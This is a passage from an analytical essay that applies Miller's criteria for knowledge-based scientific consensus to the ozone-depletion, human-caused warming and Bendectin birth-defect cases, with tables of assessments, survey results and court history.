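The speed of DuPont's change suggests that the panel's findings made the difference. The change would be very strong evidence if it had gone against the company's interests, but those interests had also changed. Maxwell (1997) argues that some producers stood to gain more than others from regulation, and that this allowed an alliance between DuPont and environmentalists. A company that is ahead in developing substitutes may welcome a ban on the old product. In August 1988 an analyst told The Christian Science Monitor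 that a full phase-out should be good business (*Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*).

The reversal therefore counts somewhat toward the diversity criterion, though less than it would if DuPont had faced only losses. McFarland's part in the panel is better evidence than the company's announcement, because the panel was judging data and the announcement was also a commercial decision. Industry continued to fund research in the field afterward. NOAA's copy of the 1989 international assessment acknowledges material from a study of CFC alternatives that fifteen CFC producers sponsored and more than 50 scientists carried out. An assessor in 1989 would have needed to be more careful about claims that the substitutes were safe than about claims that CFCs were harmful.

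### What governments decided, and when

Governments did not wait for the criteria to be met.

| Date | Decision | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 1978 | The US bans CFCs in most spray cans | Consilience partly met for the claim that CFCs reduce ozone, no measured loss |
| March 22, 1985 | Vienna Convention: countries agree to cooperate on research, with no cuts | The same, two months before the British paper on the hole |
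| September 16, 1987 | Montreal Protocol: countries agree to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century | Hole known, no consensus on its cause |
| June 1990 | London amendments: countries agree to end the use of CFCs by 2000 | Consilience met for both confirmed claims |

Negotiators in Montreal adopted the Protocol on the day of the flight that gave the clearest results, about two weeks before the expedition announced its first findings. *Protecting the ozone*, an article from the time, dates scientists' conclusion about the hole to the following winter. The negotiators therefore agreed to halve the use of these chemicals while the hole was still unexplained, based on a claim that was borderline under Miller's criteria.

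Scholars disagree about what persuaded governments to restrict CFCs. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives much of the credit to authoritative scientific assessments, which he believes influenced governments in a way that the same findings in scattered papers had not. Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist, argues that countries agreed to ambitious cuts under scientific uncertainty and that strong policy does not require consensus. He emphasizes public expectations and pressure from leading countries. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute when countries agreed to the cuts, which supports Grundmann's view. But specialists already widely agreed on the basic effect of CFCs, and the assessments Parson describes had made that agreement visible to officials.

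Neither account implies that the negotiators misjudged the evidence. Miller's criteria are about what to believe, and a government can reasonably act on a claim it only half believes if waiting could do harm. CFCs last for decades, so a delay would have committed the world to more damage whatever scientists later concluded. The criteria would have been more useful for deciding how far to trust the reassuring forecasts. A minister who noticed in 1984 that the forecasts of small ozone losses depended on a single kind of model would have had less reason to wait.

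### Later measurements

The forecast of modest losses also failed outside Antarctica. By the early 1990s, average ozone over the United States had dropped by 3.5 to 5.5% since 1979, according to figures that the campaign group NRDC took from the latest international assessment. In 1984 the Academy had expected an eventual global loss of 2 to 4%. The two figures cover different areas, but much of the US had already lost more in a dozen years than the Academy had predicted for the whole world.

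The claim that CFCs cause the damage has since passed a further test, because countries removed the suspected cause. They have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

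Single years are poor evidence of recovery because the weather affects the hole so much. The 2025 hole was small, with an ozone deficit that peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometers at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the hole together with NASA, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman, who once thought the sun was responsible for the hole, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometers larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

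The 2022 edition of the international ozone assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next edition is already out and the full report is due at the end of December. Its four co-chairs work in Britain, the United States and Rwanda, and hundreds of experts from many countries have contributed, so the community would get a better grade for diversity today than in 1988. The recovery dates are less certain than the cause of the depletion. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

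## Would they have supported the consensus on human-caused warming?

Carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air absorbs some of the infrared radiation that would otherwise escape from the Earth's surface to space, so adding more CO₂ should warm the surface. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated this effect in 1896. According to Siebesma's lecture slides, Arrhenius thought the amount of CO₂ would take 3,000 years to double. Most climate scientists now hold that human activity has caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. They reached that position in stages, and the criteria can only be applied to what they agreed on at each stage.

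### What scientists agreed on, and when

In 1979 a panel of nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney advised the US National Academy of Sciences on what would happen if CO₂ doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which began work in 1988, has since published six full assessments. Their wording on human responsibility became steadily stronger:

| Year | Position on the human role |
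|---|---|
| 1979 (Charney) | Doubling CO₂ would warm the surface by 1.5 to 4.5 °C; no claim about the cause of past warming |
| 1990 | Past warming could be natural, and clear detection of a human effect is probably at least a decade away |
| 1995 | Human influence on the climate is discernible |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the last 50 years |
| 2007 | The same, but very likely |
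| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the main cause |
| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal, and the best estimate attributes about all the warming since the late 1800s to it |

In these reports "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%.

There was no consensus in 1979 that people had caused most of the recent warming, partly because global temperature had barely changed since about 1940. A consensus about future warming was forming, though. Thomas Peterson and colleagues (2008) found 44 papers from 1965 to 1979 that predicted warming and 7 that predicted cooling. The historian Spencer Weart dates the consensus to 1995, but that year the IPCC endorsed a human influence without stating its size, and the claim that people had caused most of the warming came later.

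### Evidence for a human cause

Oreskes (2007), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, tested the theory against five hallmarks of good science:

- *Inductive support.* Thermometer records covering more than 150 years showed a rise of 0.6 to 0.7 °C.
- *Successful prediction.* Arrhenius and others had predicted warming before anyone could measure it. In 1980 Syukuro Manabe also predicted that the polar regions would warm most, because melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. An Arctic assessment confirmed this in 2004.
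- *Survival of attempts to refute it.* Opponents had tried for years to find a fatal flaw, without success.
- *Consilience.* Thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and corals all indicated warming.
- *Explanatory success.* Natural variability explained the observations less well than greenhouse gases did.

Miller objects that the consensus contributes nothing to this defense. The objection does not weaken her evidence, but it does reveal a practical difficulty, because a reader who has to judge all five hallmarks gains nothing from knowing that the experts agree.

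Her examples of consilience also have a gap. They show that the planet is warming, which it would do under a brighter sun as well. Apparent consilience for the claim about human responsibility has to come from evidence that separates the possible causes:

| Observation | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The share of carbon-13 in atmospheric CO₂ is falling, as it would if the added carbon came from fossil fuels or plants | The added CO₂ came from volcanoes or the oceans |
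| Satellites detect less infrared escaping at the wavelengths that CO₂ absorbs | Extra CO₂ has no effect |
| The sun's output has not risen since satellites began measuring it in 1978 | The sun caused the recent warming |
| The oceans have gained heat | The air warmed by taking heat from the oceans |
| The stratosphere has cooled while the air below has warmed | The sun caused the recent warming |

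The cooling of the stratosphere is particularly useful evidence because scientists predicted it, and common sense would not suggest it. At those heights CO₂ mostly helps the air radiate heat into space, so adding more CO₂ cools the air, whereas a brighter sun would warm it. Oreskes notes that in 1965 Roger Revelle and his colleagues told the US government that the extra CO₂ would almost certainly change the temperature of the stratosphere by 2000. Two years later, Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that the stratosphere would cool.

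Ozone loss also cools the stratosphere, especially its lower part, so an assessor in 1995 could not have attributed all the observed cooling to CO₂. The effect of CO₂ is clearer higher up. Benjamin Santer and colleagues (2023) found that adding measurements from 25 to 50 kilometers made the human fingerprint five times easier to detect.

In 1995 there was also serious contrary evidence. John Christy and Roy Spencer's satellite record showed slight cooling in the lower atmosphere since 1979, while surface thermometers showed warming. Over the next decade other researchers found errors in the record. For example, the satellites had been losing height, and the time of day they passed over each place had drifted. The corrected versions show warming. Scientists had not answered this objection in 1995, but they had by 2007.

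### Did the early projections come true?

Many computer models of the climate can share one omission, the same weakness that misled ozone scientists in 1984. Oreskes describes an experiment in which members of the public ran variants of a single model on home computers. Nearly all of the 2,579 runs with doubled CO₂ showed warming of 2 to 8 °C within fifteen years. She concedes that all the variants would be wrong if the model's basic conception was wrong. Modelers also adjust their models to reproduce past temperatures, which makes the models hard to refute with old data.

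Forecasts are a better test. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations, four projected too much warming and three too little. A projection can fail because the model's response to greenhouse gases is wrong or because its makers misjudged future emissions, so the researchers also compared the warming per unit of added heating. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with the observations.

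James Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the adjustment matters. In its middle scenario, the planet warmed about 50% faster than it actually did, mostly because the scenario assumed that people would release more methane and CFCs than they did. CFCs are greenhouse gases, and Hansen could not have known how thoroughly countries would restrict them.

In the early 1970s, scientists projected a rise in temperature after some thirty years without one. Projecting more warming around 2000 was easier, because warming was already under way. The warming claim also depends less on models than the ozone forecasts did. Oreskes points out that one could reject every climate model and still accept the claim, because Arrhenius and the British engineer Guy Callendar had predicted warming before computer models existed.

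### Counting the scientists who agree

Oreskes was also the first to measure the agreement systematically. In 2004 she published an analysis of 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that contained the phrase "global climate change". About 20% explicitly endorsed the consensus, none rejected it, and roughly half dealt with the effects of climate change. According to the notes to her 2018 update of the chapter, the sample included the paper that critics most often sent her as a counterexample, by Willie Soon and colleagues. Soon and his colleagues had written that their review did not disprove a significant human influence.

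None of the 928 papers in the sample rejected the consensus, which is strong evidence that such papers were rare. If 1% of all papers had rejected it, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been 0.99⁹²⁸, or about 1 in 11,000. If 0.3% had, the chance would have been about 6%. So the result is compatible with perhaps thirty dissenting papers among the ten thousand or more that Oreskes thought the field had published.

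Later studies used larger samples. John Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, had volunteers rate abstracts and asked authors to rate their own papers. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for newer papers. Krista Myers and colleagues (2021) instead surveyed geoscientists.

| Study | Sample | Result |
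|---|---|---|
| Oreskes | 928 abstracts, 1993–2003 | None rejected the consensus |
| Cook and colleagues | 11,944 abstracts, 1991–2011 | 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position |
| Lynas and colleagues | 3,000 papers drawn at random from 88,125 published since 2012 | 4 were skeptical |
| Myers and colleagues | 2,780 geoscientists, about a quarter of those invited | 91% blamed mostly human activity, as did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate experts |

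The familiar figure of 97% comes from Cook's study and leaves out the abstracts that took no position. Critics object that this omits two thirds of the sample. But silence can be evidence of consensus in Miller's sense, which concerns what a community takes for granted. For example, few biologists announce that they accept evolution. When Cook's team asked authors about their full papers, the share without a position dropped to about 35%, and 97% of the remaining papers endorsed the consensus. The economist Richard Tol argued that rating errors had inflated the result and put the figure nearer 91%, though he did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

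A more damaging objection is that the raters were looking mainly for agreement that people cause some of the warming, not most of it. Oreskes asked whether papers refuted the statement that climate change is occurring and that human activities are "at least part of the reason why". Most of Cook's endorsements were implicit or didn't say how much of the warming people cause. Only 64 abstracts explicitly said that people cause most of it, and David Legates and colleagues (2015) accepted only 41 of those. About ten explicitly put the human share below half, but samples this small can't establish the size of a consensus. Myers's survey is better evidence of agreement that people cause most of the warming, because it asked about that, but three quarters of the people invited did not reply.

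In *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice* (Pham, 2020), the philosopher Michelle Pham argues that counting individual opinions is the wrong test. The IPCC's position is the joint product of people with different specialties, none of whom could assess the whole report, so a count doesn't measure its worth. Pham would instead look at how well the collaboration works, for instance whether it gives credit fairly, treats participants with respect and holds its leaders accountable, and thinks the IPCC generally does well by these standards. These standards seem more useful for detecting a dysfunctional group than a mistaken one, since the members of a fair and respectful team can all rely on the same bad measurement.

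The ulcer case shows the limits of counting most clearly. A similar count of the papers that Radomski and colleagues searched would have found about 97% support for an explanation without bacteria. A high percentage shows that a consensus exists, but the reasons to trust it have to come from elsewhere. The climate literature does differ from the ulcer literature in one reassuring way. About a quarter of Oreskes's 928 abstracts dealt with methods of measurement or with past climates, the kind of research most likely to turn up contrary evidence.

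### One range with several meanings

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming of the surface if CO₂ doubles. Because each doubling adds about the same amount of heating, the warming for any other increase is roughly

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where S is the sensitivity and C/C₀ is the ratio of the new concentration to the old. CO₂ has risen by about half since the nineteenth century, and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58. On its own, that increase would eventually cause about 0.9 °C of warming if the sensitivity is 1.5 °C, and 2.6 °C if it is 4.5 °C.

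The Charney panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity lasted for decades. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues (1998) asked why it was so stable when the models kept changing. According to Lahn's summary of their study in *Boundary Objects*, modelers first used climate sensitivity to compare models. Assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect, and by 1995 policymakers were treating it as a measurable property of the planet. Van der Sluijs and colleagues argue that the concept's imprecise meaning helped it last because it let groups with different concerns work together.

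Miller cites this study in his discussion of social calibration, alongside the Cairo conference on population and its ambiguous terms. The comparison is fair for the range, because early reports attached no probability to it. One reader could take 4.5 °C as the most that was physically plausible, and another as the highest result from a handful of models. The comparison is a much weaker objection to the claim that people are warming the climate. Every value in the range implies appreciable warming, so scientists who disagreed about what the endpoints meant could still agree that warming would be appreciable.

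The range has since acquired a clearer meaning and become narrower:

| Assessment | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | About 3 | None |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | None given | At least 66% |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 | At least 66% |

As late as 2018, Hausfather wrote in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* that the question had no clear answer yet. Much of the later progress came from *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, by Sherwood, Webb and 23 colleagues (2020). The paper combined research on clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past, and found a 66% probability that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The low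 estimates that had persisted since 1979 became hard to defend because all three kinds of evidence counted against them.

The word "agreement" is similarly ambiguous in the IPCC's own reports. Authors rate their confidence in a finding partly by the amount and quality of the evidence and partly by the "degree of agreement", which sounds like a measure of how many experts accept the finding. In *"Agreement" in the IPCC Confidence Measure*, William Rehg and Kent Staley (2017) examined the term's use in the fifth assessment. In the limited set of passages they studied, it tended to describe how far research findings converged in supporting a claim, not how many researchers accepted it. If that is typical, a "high agreement" rating is closer to a report of apparent consilience than of consensus. An outsider who treats the rating and the consensus as two separate reasons for belief may be counting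 some of the same evidence twice.

### Who takes part, and whether they think alike

Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* quotes the IPCC's publicity for its 2007 assessment, which listed more than 450 lead authors, 800 contributing authors and 2,500 expert reviewers from over 130 countries. Women made up less than 5% of IPCC authors in 1990 and about 20% in the fifth assessment. For the sixth, the panel chose 721 experts from 90 countries, of whom 33% were women and 44% came from developing countries or economies in transition. For the seventh, which is still in preparation, it chose 664 experts from 111 countries, of whom 46% are women. These figures cover all the panel's work, including economics and policy, so they are only a rough guide to the people who study the causes of warming.

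Diversity of interests is probably more important here. Government representatives, including those of major oil exporters, approve the summaries line by line together with the scientists. Their approval is political, but the exporters have a strong reason to block a claim that the evidence doesn't support.

Scientists employed by the oil industry reached similar conclusions. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) examined projections that Exxon's researchers had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The projections averaged 0.2 °C of warming per decade, and 63% to 83% of them proved accurate. Meanwhile, ExxonMobil ran advertisements, which Oreskes describes, suggesting that climate science was too uncertain to justify action. An outsider in 1995 could not have used the internal work, but there was a public example by 2012. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the temperature records,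 reanalyzed them with a team funded in part by a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. He confirmed the warming and concluded that people had caused almost all of it.

Even a varied group can suffer from groupthink, in which members suppress doubts to preserve harmony. Miriam Solomon has long warned that deliberation can cause this, and in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* she argues that laypeople can and should examine how experts reached their agreement. Hulme gives some reasons for concern about the IPCC. For example, its rules allow minority reports on the summaries, but members rarely use them.

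The best-documented complaint concerns sea level. In 2007 the IPCC largely discounted new and uncertain research on how quickly ice sheets might break up. Hansen blamed the resulting low projections on scientists' reticence, and Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than a consensus. The pressure to agree seems to have made the panel more cautious, and its projections, like the ozone forecasts of 1984, were too reassuring. The episode is weak support for critics who think groupthink invented or inflated the human role in warming.

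In *Climate Science, Character, and the "Hard-Won" Consensus*, Brent Ranalli (2012) describes a standard that both sides of the climate debate seem to share. People trust a consensus more when its members had to overcome real doubts, and they judge this partly by the experts' character. Defenders portray climate scientists as open, disinterested and skeptical, while critics portray them as secretive and partisan. Both sides appeal to ideals of scientific conduct that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in the 1940s.

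Ranalli shows that the standard is popular, but not that climate scientists met it. The sequence of assessments suggests that they did. In 1990 the IPCC declined to attribute the warming so far to people, and it did not say until 2001 that they had "likely" caused most of it. A group eager to agree would probably have moved faster. This evidence is not conclusive, because later authors inherit their predecessors' wording and might strengthen it out of habit. Better evidence is that scientists resolved particular doubts, such as the conflict between satellite and thermometer records, in ways that outsiders could check.

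### Scores from 1979 to today

The global warming debate was one of the disputes Miller had in mind when he proposed his criteria, and people have already used them to defend this consensus. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, published an explainer based on a lecture from an online course. In *Publishing a long overdue explainer about a scientific consensus*, BaerbelW (2022) goes through the three criteria, finds that the climate consensus meets them all, and tells readers they can be confident it is correct.

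That goes further than Miller does. The explainer's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion requires. Its warming indicators, such as melting glaciers and rising seas, do not distinguish human causes from natural ones. As evidence of diversity, it cites more than 80 national science academies that agree on human-caused warming, with none opposed. Their agreement rules out a merely national prejudice, but the academies probably relied on much the same research.

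Hulme is more doubtful. He thinks the first two criteria are especially hard to meet for a body that combines so many disciplines, and that choosing authors partly by nationality is in tension with choosing them for expertise. These doubts apply mainly to the IPCC's work as a whole. He accepts that researchers who study the causes of warming agree with high confidence, and contrasts this with subjects such as thawing permafrost, on which confidence is low.

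Neither source grades the consensus at different dates, so the grades below are a new application of Miller's definitions.

| Claim | As of | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More CO₂ will noticeably warm the climate | 1979 | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline |
| Human influence is discernible | 1995 | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline |
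| People cause most recent warming | 1979 and 1995 | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | No consensus to assess |
| People cause most recent warming | 2007 | Met | Met | Partly met | Borderline |
| People cause most recent warming | Today | Met | Met | Met | Passes |

For 1979, consilience is only partly met because the support came from physics and a few models, and there was not yet a clear rise in temperature. Eight of Charney's nine panelists worked in the United States and all were men, although scientists elsewhere, including in the Soviet Union, had reached similar conclusions. For 1995, calibration is partly met because "discernible" could mean a small human influence or a dominant one. By 2007, the claim has the same grades as plate tectonics in 1970.

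Today's grade for diversity is the most debatable. Institutions in rich countries still do most of the research. An assessor who gave this fact more weight than the range of interests involved would call the criterion partly met and the result borderline.

This is the first pass in any of these cases, but it can't yet count as a success for the criteria in the way that a pass for plate tectonics would have. Direct measurements later confirmed plate tectonics, whereas the current verdict on what caused the warming comes from the same community whose agreement is being scored, using more and better data of the same kinds. The 1979 forecast has had a more independent test, because the planet has since warmed by roughly as much as the models of the time implied.

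## What happened when the criteria were applied to the drug Bendectin?

Bendectin was a tablet for the nausea and vomiting of early pregnancy. Around 1980, as many as a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it, and hundreds of families sued its manufacturer, Merrell Dow, over birth defects. Scientists came to agree that the drug had not caused the defects, and US courts came to rely on that consensus. This is the only historical case here to which Miller himself applied his criteria. He concluded that the consensus was not knowledge based, but most later evidence has supported the consensus.

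### The lawsuits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Bendectin in 1956. The tablet contained an antihistamine (doxylamine), vitamin B6 (pyridoxine) and a drug for gut spasms (dicyclomine). The company dropped dicyclomine in 1976 because it did not relieve nausea. Parents had reason to be nervous, since the sedative thalidomide had caused severe limb defects in babies around 1960. From the late 1960s, doctors wrote to medical journals about birth defects after Bendectin use, and the press and law firms took up the story, as the FDA officials Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues recount in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (2014).

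In September 1980 an FDA advisory committee reviewed 13 studies of pregnant women. Eleven found no association with birth defects, and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The committee unanimously concluded that the data as a whole showed no association. By 1983 the company still faced more than 300 lawsuits, and its insurance cost $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug. It stopped selling Bendectin that June. In 1999 the FDA agreed that safety was not the reason (*Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety*).

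In the early 1980s, trial courts tended to rule for the families. In 1985, a jury rejected the claims of more than 800 plaintiffs in one combined trial, and judges increasingly ended cases before they reached a jury. The best-known case is that of Jason Daubert, who was born with a limb defect. According to the National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002), the trial court accepted one expert's review of the literature and excluded eight experts who blamed the drug. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld that decision in 1991, relying on earlier rulings and on the test of general acceptance among scientists. In 1993, the Supreme Court told judges to check for themselves whether expert testimony is reliable. General acceptance became one of four signs of reliability, along with testability, peer review and a known error rate.

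### Four kinds of evidence

In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller sorts the evidence into four kinds, drawing on a book about the litigation by the legal scholar Joseph Sanders:

| Evidence | Main weakness | Findings on Bendectin |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical similarity to other drugs | Very similar molecules can have very different effects | Suggestive at most |
| Cells and tissue in the laboratory | A living body may break a chemical down or concentrate it in one organ | Mostly no effect, except at concentrations far above those in patients |
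| Live animals | Almost anything is harmful at a large enough dose, and species differ | Mixed |
| Human epidemiology | Mothers misremember what they took, groups differ in hidden ways, and small effects are hard to detect | Mostly no effect |

Experts disagreed about how to combine these. Animal tests rarely miss a dangerous drug. Since the law began to require them, no new drug is known to have caused an epidemic of birth defects. But the tests also raise many false alarms, so Sanders thinks they suit regulators, who want to prevent harm, better than courts, which have to explain harm that has already happened. Miller objects that nobody had decided beforehand how many false alarms a court should tolerate.

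There is also no single accepted way to convert an animal's dose into a human dose. In a large rat study, the highest dose harmed fetuses and killed some of the mothers. *Bendectin*, a review of the medical literature by Brent (1995), puts that dose at more than 1,000 times the human dose, while the FDA's 2013 *Cross Discipline Team Leader Review* puts what appears to be the same dose at 97 times. Brent was a specialist in birth defects who had testified for the manufacturer in four lawsuits.

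Human studies also produce false alarms. Brent cites a study of 31,564 newborns in California in which researchers looked for links between the drug and 58 kinds of defect. They found three and said this was exactly what chance would produce, since 5% of 58 is 2.9. That comparison is slightly too generous to the drug, because about half of all chance findings should make it look protective, and all three made it look harmful. If the 58 comparisons were independent, the probability of three or more harmful findings by chance would be about 18%, which is still unremarkable.

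The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Barry Nace, compared the evidence to a mosaic, in which pieces that show little separately form a picture together. Weak evidence can add up in this way only if each piece is more probable when the drug is harmful than when it is harmless. If harmless drugs injured rats at enormous doses as often as harmful drugs did, no number of such results would change the odds that the drug is harmful.

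### Miller's verdict

Miller does not grade *social calibration*. He thinks the consensus fails the other two criteria.

In Miller's view, the consensus fails *apparent consilience* because it rested on one kind of evidence. Epidemiology prevailed while the animal studies were still inconclusive. Of nine animal studies from 1981 to 1988, three found no harm, four found harm and two were unclear. In 1985 a group of toxicologists wrote to the journal *Teratology* that they doubted whether anyone had established the drug's safety. Animal research nearly stopped around then, and Miller quotes Sanders's explanation that demand for it fell because courts increasingly refused to rely on it.

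It fails *social diversity* for a related reason. Epidemiologists and toxicologists belong to different social circles, and Miller holds that in practice only the epidemiologists had agreed.

If this is right, the courts relied on a consensus they had helped create. Gary Edmond and David Mercer had already argued this in a history of the litigation. This is a serious objection to citing the consensus in court, but it doesn't apply to all of the agreement, because the FDA's committee reached its unanimous conclusion in 1980, several years before judges turned against animal studies.

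Miller remarks that Bendectin's manufacturer had the money and the motive to promote favorable research and suppress the rest, but he gives no example and does not base his verdict on the company's influence.

### Schachtman's reply

Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who has defended companies in product liability cases, attacked the paper in *Diclegis and Vacuous Philosophy of Science*, a post on his website. He clearly sympathizes with defendants, and elsewhere calls plaintiffs' lawyers "the lawsuit industry", but his factual claims can be checked.

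He says the company funded some early studies, but many neutrally funded studies existed by the time the consensus formed. Brent's list of animal studies partly confirms this. FDA scientists planned and ran the large rat study, but the manufacturer supported an important study of monkeys and baboons.

Schachtman also argues that human data rightly outweighed animal data, because the question was about humans. It's hard to disagree, given how many pregnancies researchers had studied. He adds that scientists kept experimenting on animals with thalidomide long after doctors stopped giving it to pregnant women, and lost interest in Bendectin only because the human studies had answered the question. That may be so, but Sanders could also be right that the courts reduced the demand.

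His most damaging complaint is that Miller never looked at the studies. Miller's paper cites none of them directly, only an editorial and two letters, and takes its counts from Sanders. Miller could answer that his criteria are meant for people who can't evaluate studies. He maintains that judging a consensus means judging a community, which judges and juries are qualified to do. But counting the studies gives them equal weight, and some were much weaker evidence than others. Two of the animal studies on Brent's list were by William McBride, a witness for the plaintiffs. He reported malformed rabbits and miscarriages in marmosets after very large doses. An Australian tribunal later found that he had falsified data in research on another drug. In the monkey study, some fetuses had a hole between the lower chambers of the heart, but full-term infants did not, and the FDA took this to mean that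 the hole had closed late. An outsider who knows only that four of nine studies found harm will probably overestimate how much the evidence conflicted.

Schachtman is less fair when he says Miller thinks scientists abandoned animal research prematurely. Miller explicitly declines to say so, because the drug was already off the market and the money may have been better spent elsewhere.

### A second scoring

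The same definitions also allow a milder conclusion. The second row below is a new scoring as of 1989, when Merrell Dow asked the trial court to dismiss the Daubert case.

| Assessor | Calibration | Consilience | Diversity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Not scored | Unmet | Unmet | Fails |
| New scoring, 1989 | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Borderline |

The calibration criterion is only partly met because toxicologists and epidemiologists disagreed about what kind of evidence could settle the question. Their dispute seems to fit more naturally under calibration than under diversity.

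Whether the evidence was consilient depends largely on whether epidemiology counts as one line of evidence or several. Some researchers asked mothers of affected children what they had taken, which relies on memory. Others followed pregnant women over time. A third source, national birth-defect rates, doesn't require knowing what any individual took. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than Miller allows. The known contrary evidence had also been discussed, since *Teratology* printed the toxicologists' letter alongside a reply and an editorial. Still, the animal results were too mixed for a full pass.

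Experts outside epidemiology also agreed. Brent was a professor of pediatrics and developmental biology, and the rat study's lead author also testified for the manufacturer. Agreement among such people increases the diversity of training, though many of them had ties to the same company.

Two assessors can therefore apply the criteria to the same facts and disagree about whether the consensus fails. A judge would have had no obvious way to choose between them.

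### What later research found

Brent reports the results of two teams that pooled the human studies, Einarson and colleagues (1988) and McKeigue and colleagues (1994), the second of which combined 27 studies. The largest later study, *Antiemetic use in pregnancy and the risk of major congenital malformations* by Bérard, Sheehy and colleagues, covers births in Quebec from 1998 to 2015. Murphy, Cirillo and colleagues (2023) looked for a different harm in *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer*. In the table, 1 means no difference between exposed and unexposed children.

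| Study | Outcome | Relative risk (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Einarson and colleagues, studies that followed groups of women | Birth defects | 1.01 (0.66–1.55) |
| McKeigue and colleagues | Any birth defect | 0.95 (0.88–1.04) |
| McKeigue and colleagues | Limb defects | 1.12 (0.83–1.48) |
| Bérard and colleagues | Any major birth defect | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) |
| Bérard and colleagues | Nervous system defects | 1.25 (1.06–1.47) |
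| Murphy and colleagues | Colorectal cancer in adulthood | 3.38 (1.69–6.77) |

The pooled results rule out a large increase in birth defects overall, and national rates are consistent with this. If a quarter of pregnant women took a drug that doubled the risk of a defect, the national rate would fall by a fifth once sales ended. Slaughter and colleagues report that birth defects were as common in 1985–87 as at the peak of Bendectin's use. However, a 7% increase in risk would have changed the national rate by less than 2%, which is too little for anyone to have noticed.

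That is the size of the effect in Quebec, where 45,623 pregnant women had taken the two remaining ingredients in the first trimester. If the drug caused the difference, it would account for roughly 5 extra major defects per 1,000 of these pregnancies. The range barely overlaps with that of McKeigue and colleagues, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Prescrire, an independent drug bulletin, notes that the researchers also found about twice as much spina bifida, but warns of possible bias. Women who take a nausea drug differ from women who don't, for example in how much nausea they have.

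Researchers on both sides of this evidence have conflicts of interest. Steven Lamm, who appears on Brent's list of defense witnesses, coauthored the 1994 pooled analysis and a later study of national rates. Bérard has consulted for plaintiffs in lawsuits over antidepressants and birth defects, as Neuroscience News noted in *Heightened Risk of Birth Defects With Antidepressants Prescribed During Pregnancy*.

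In April 2013 the FDA approved the same two ingredients under the name Diclegis. Schachtman treats this as a further test that the consensus passed, but it was a weak one. The new clinical trial was designed to test whether the tablets relieve nausea, which they did slightly. The evidence that they don't cause birth defects came largely from existing data on Bendectin.

The approval is even less informative about the version with dicyclomine. In *Richardson v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1986), for example, the mother had taken Bendectin in the summer of 1975, before the company changed the formula. Murphy and colleagues point out that some studies of births from 1970 to 1977 found more heart or digestive defects, while later research mostly covered the two-ingredient version and found no increase. Their own study followed children born between 1959 and 1967. Among the 1,014 whose mothers had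 taken Bendectin, 12 later developed colorectal cancer, compared with about 4 expected from the rate among the other children. They suspect dicyclomine. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but the consensus covered only birth defects, not cancer in middle age, so it did not establish that Bendectin was safe in every respect.

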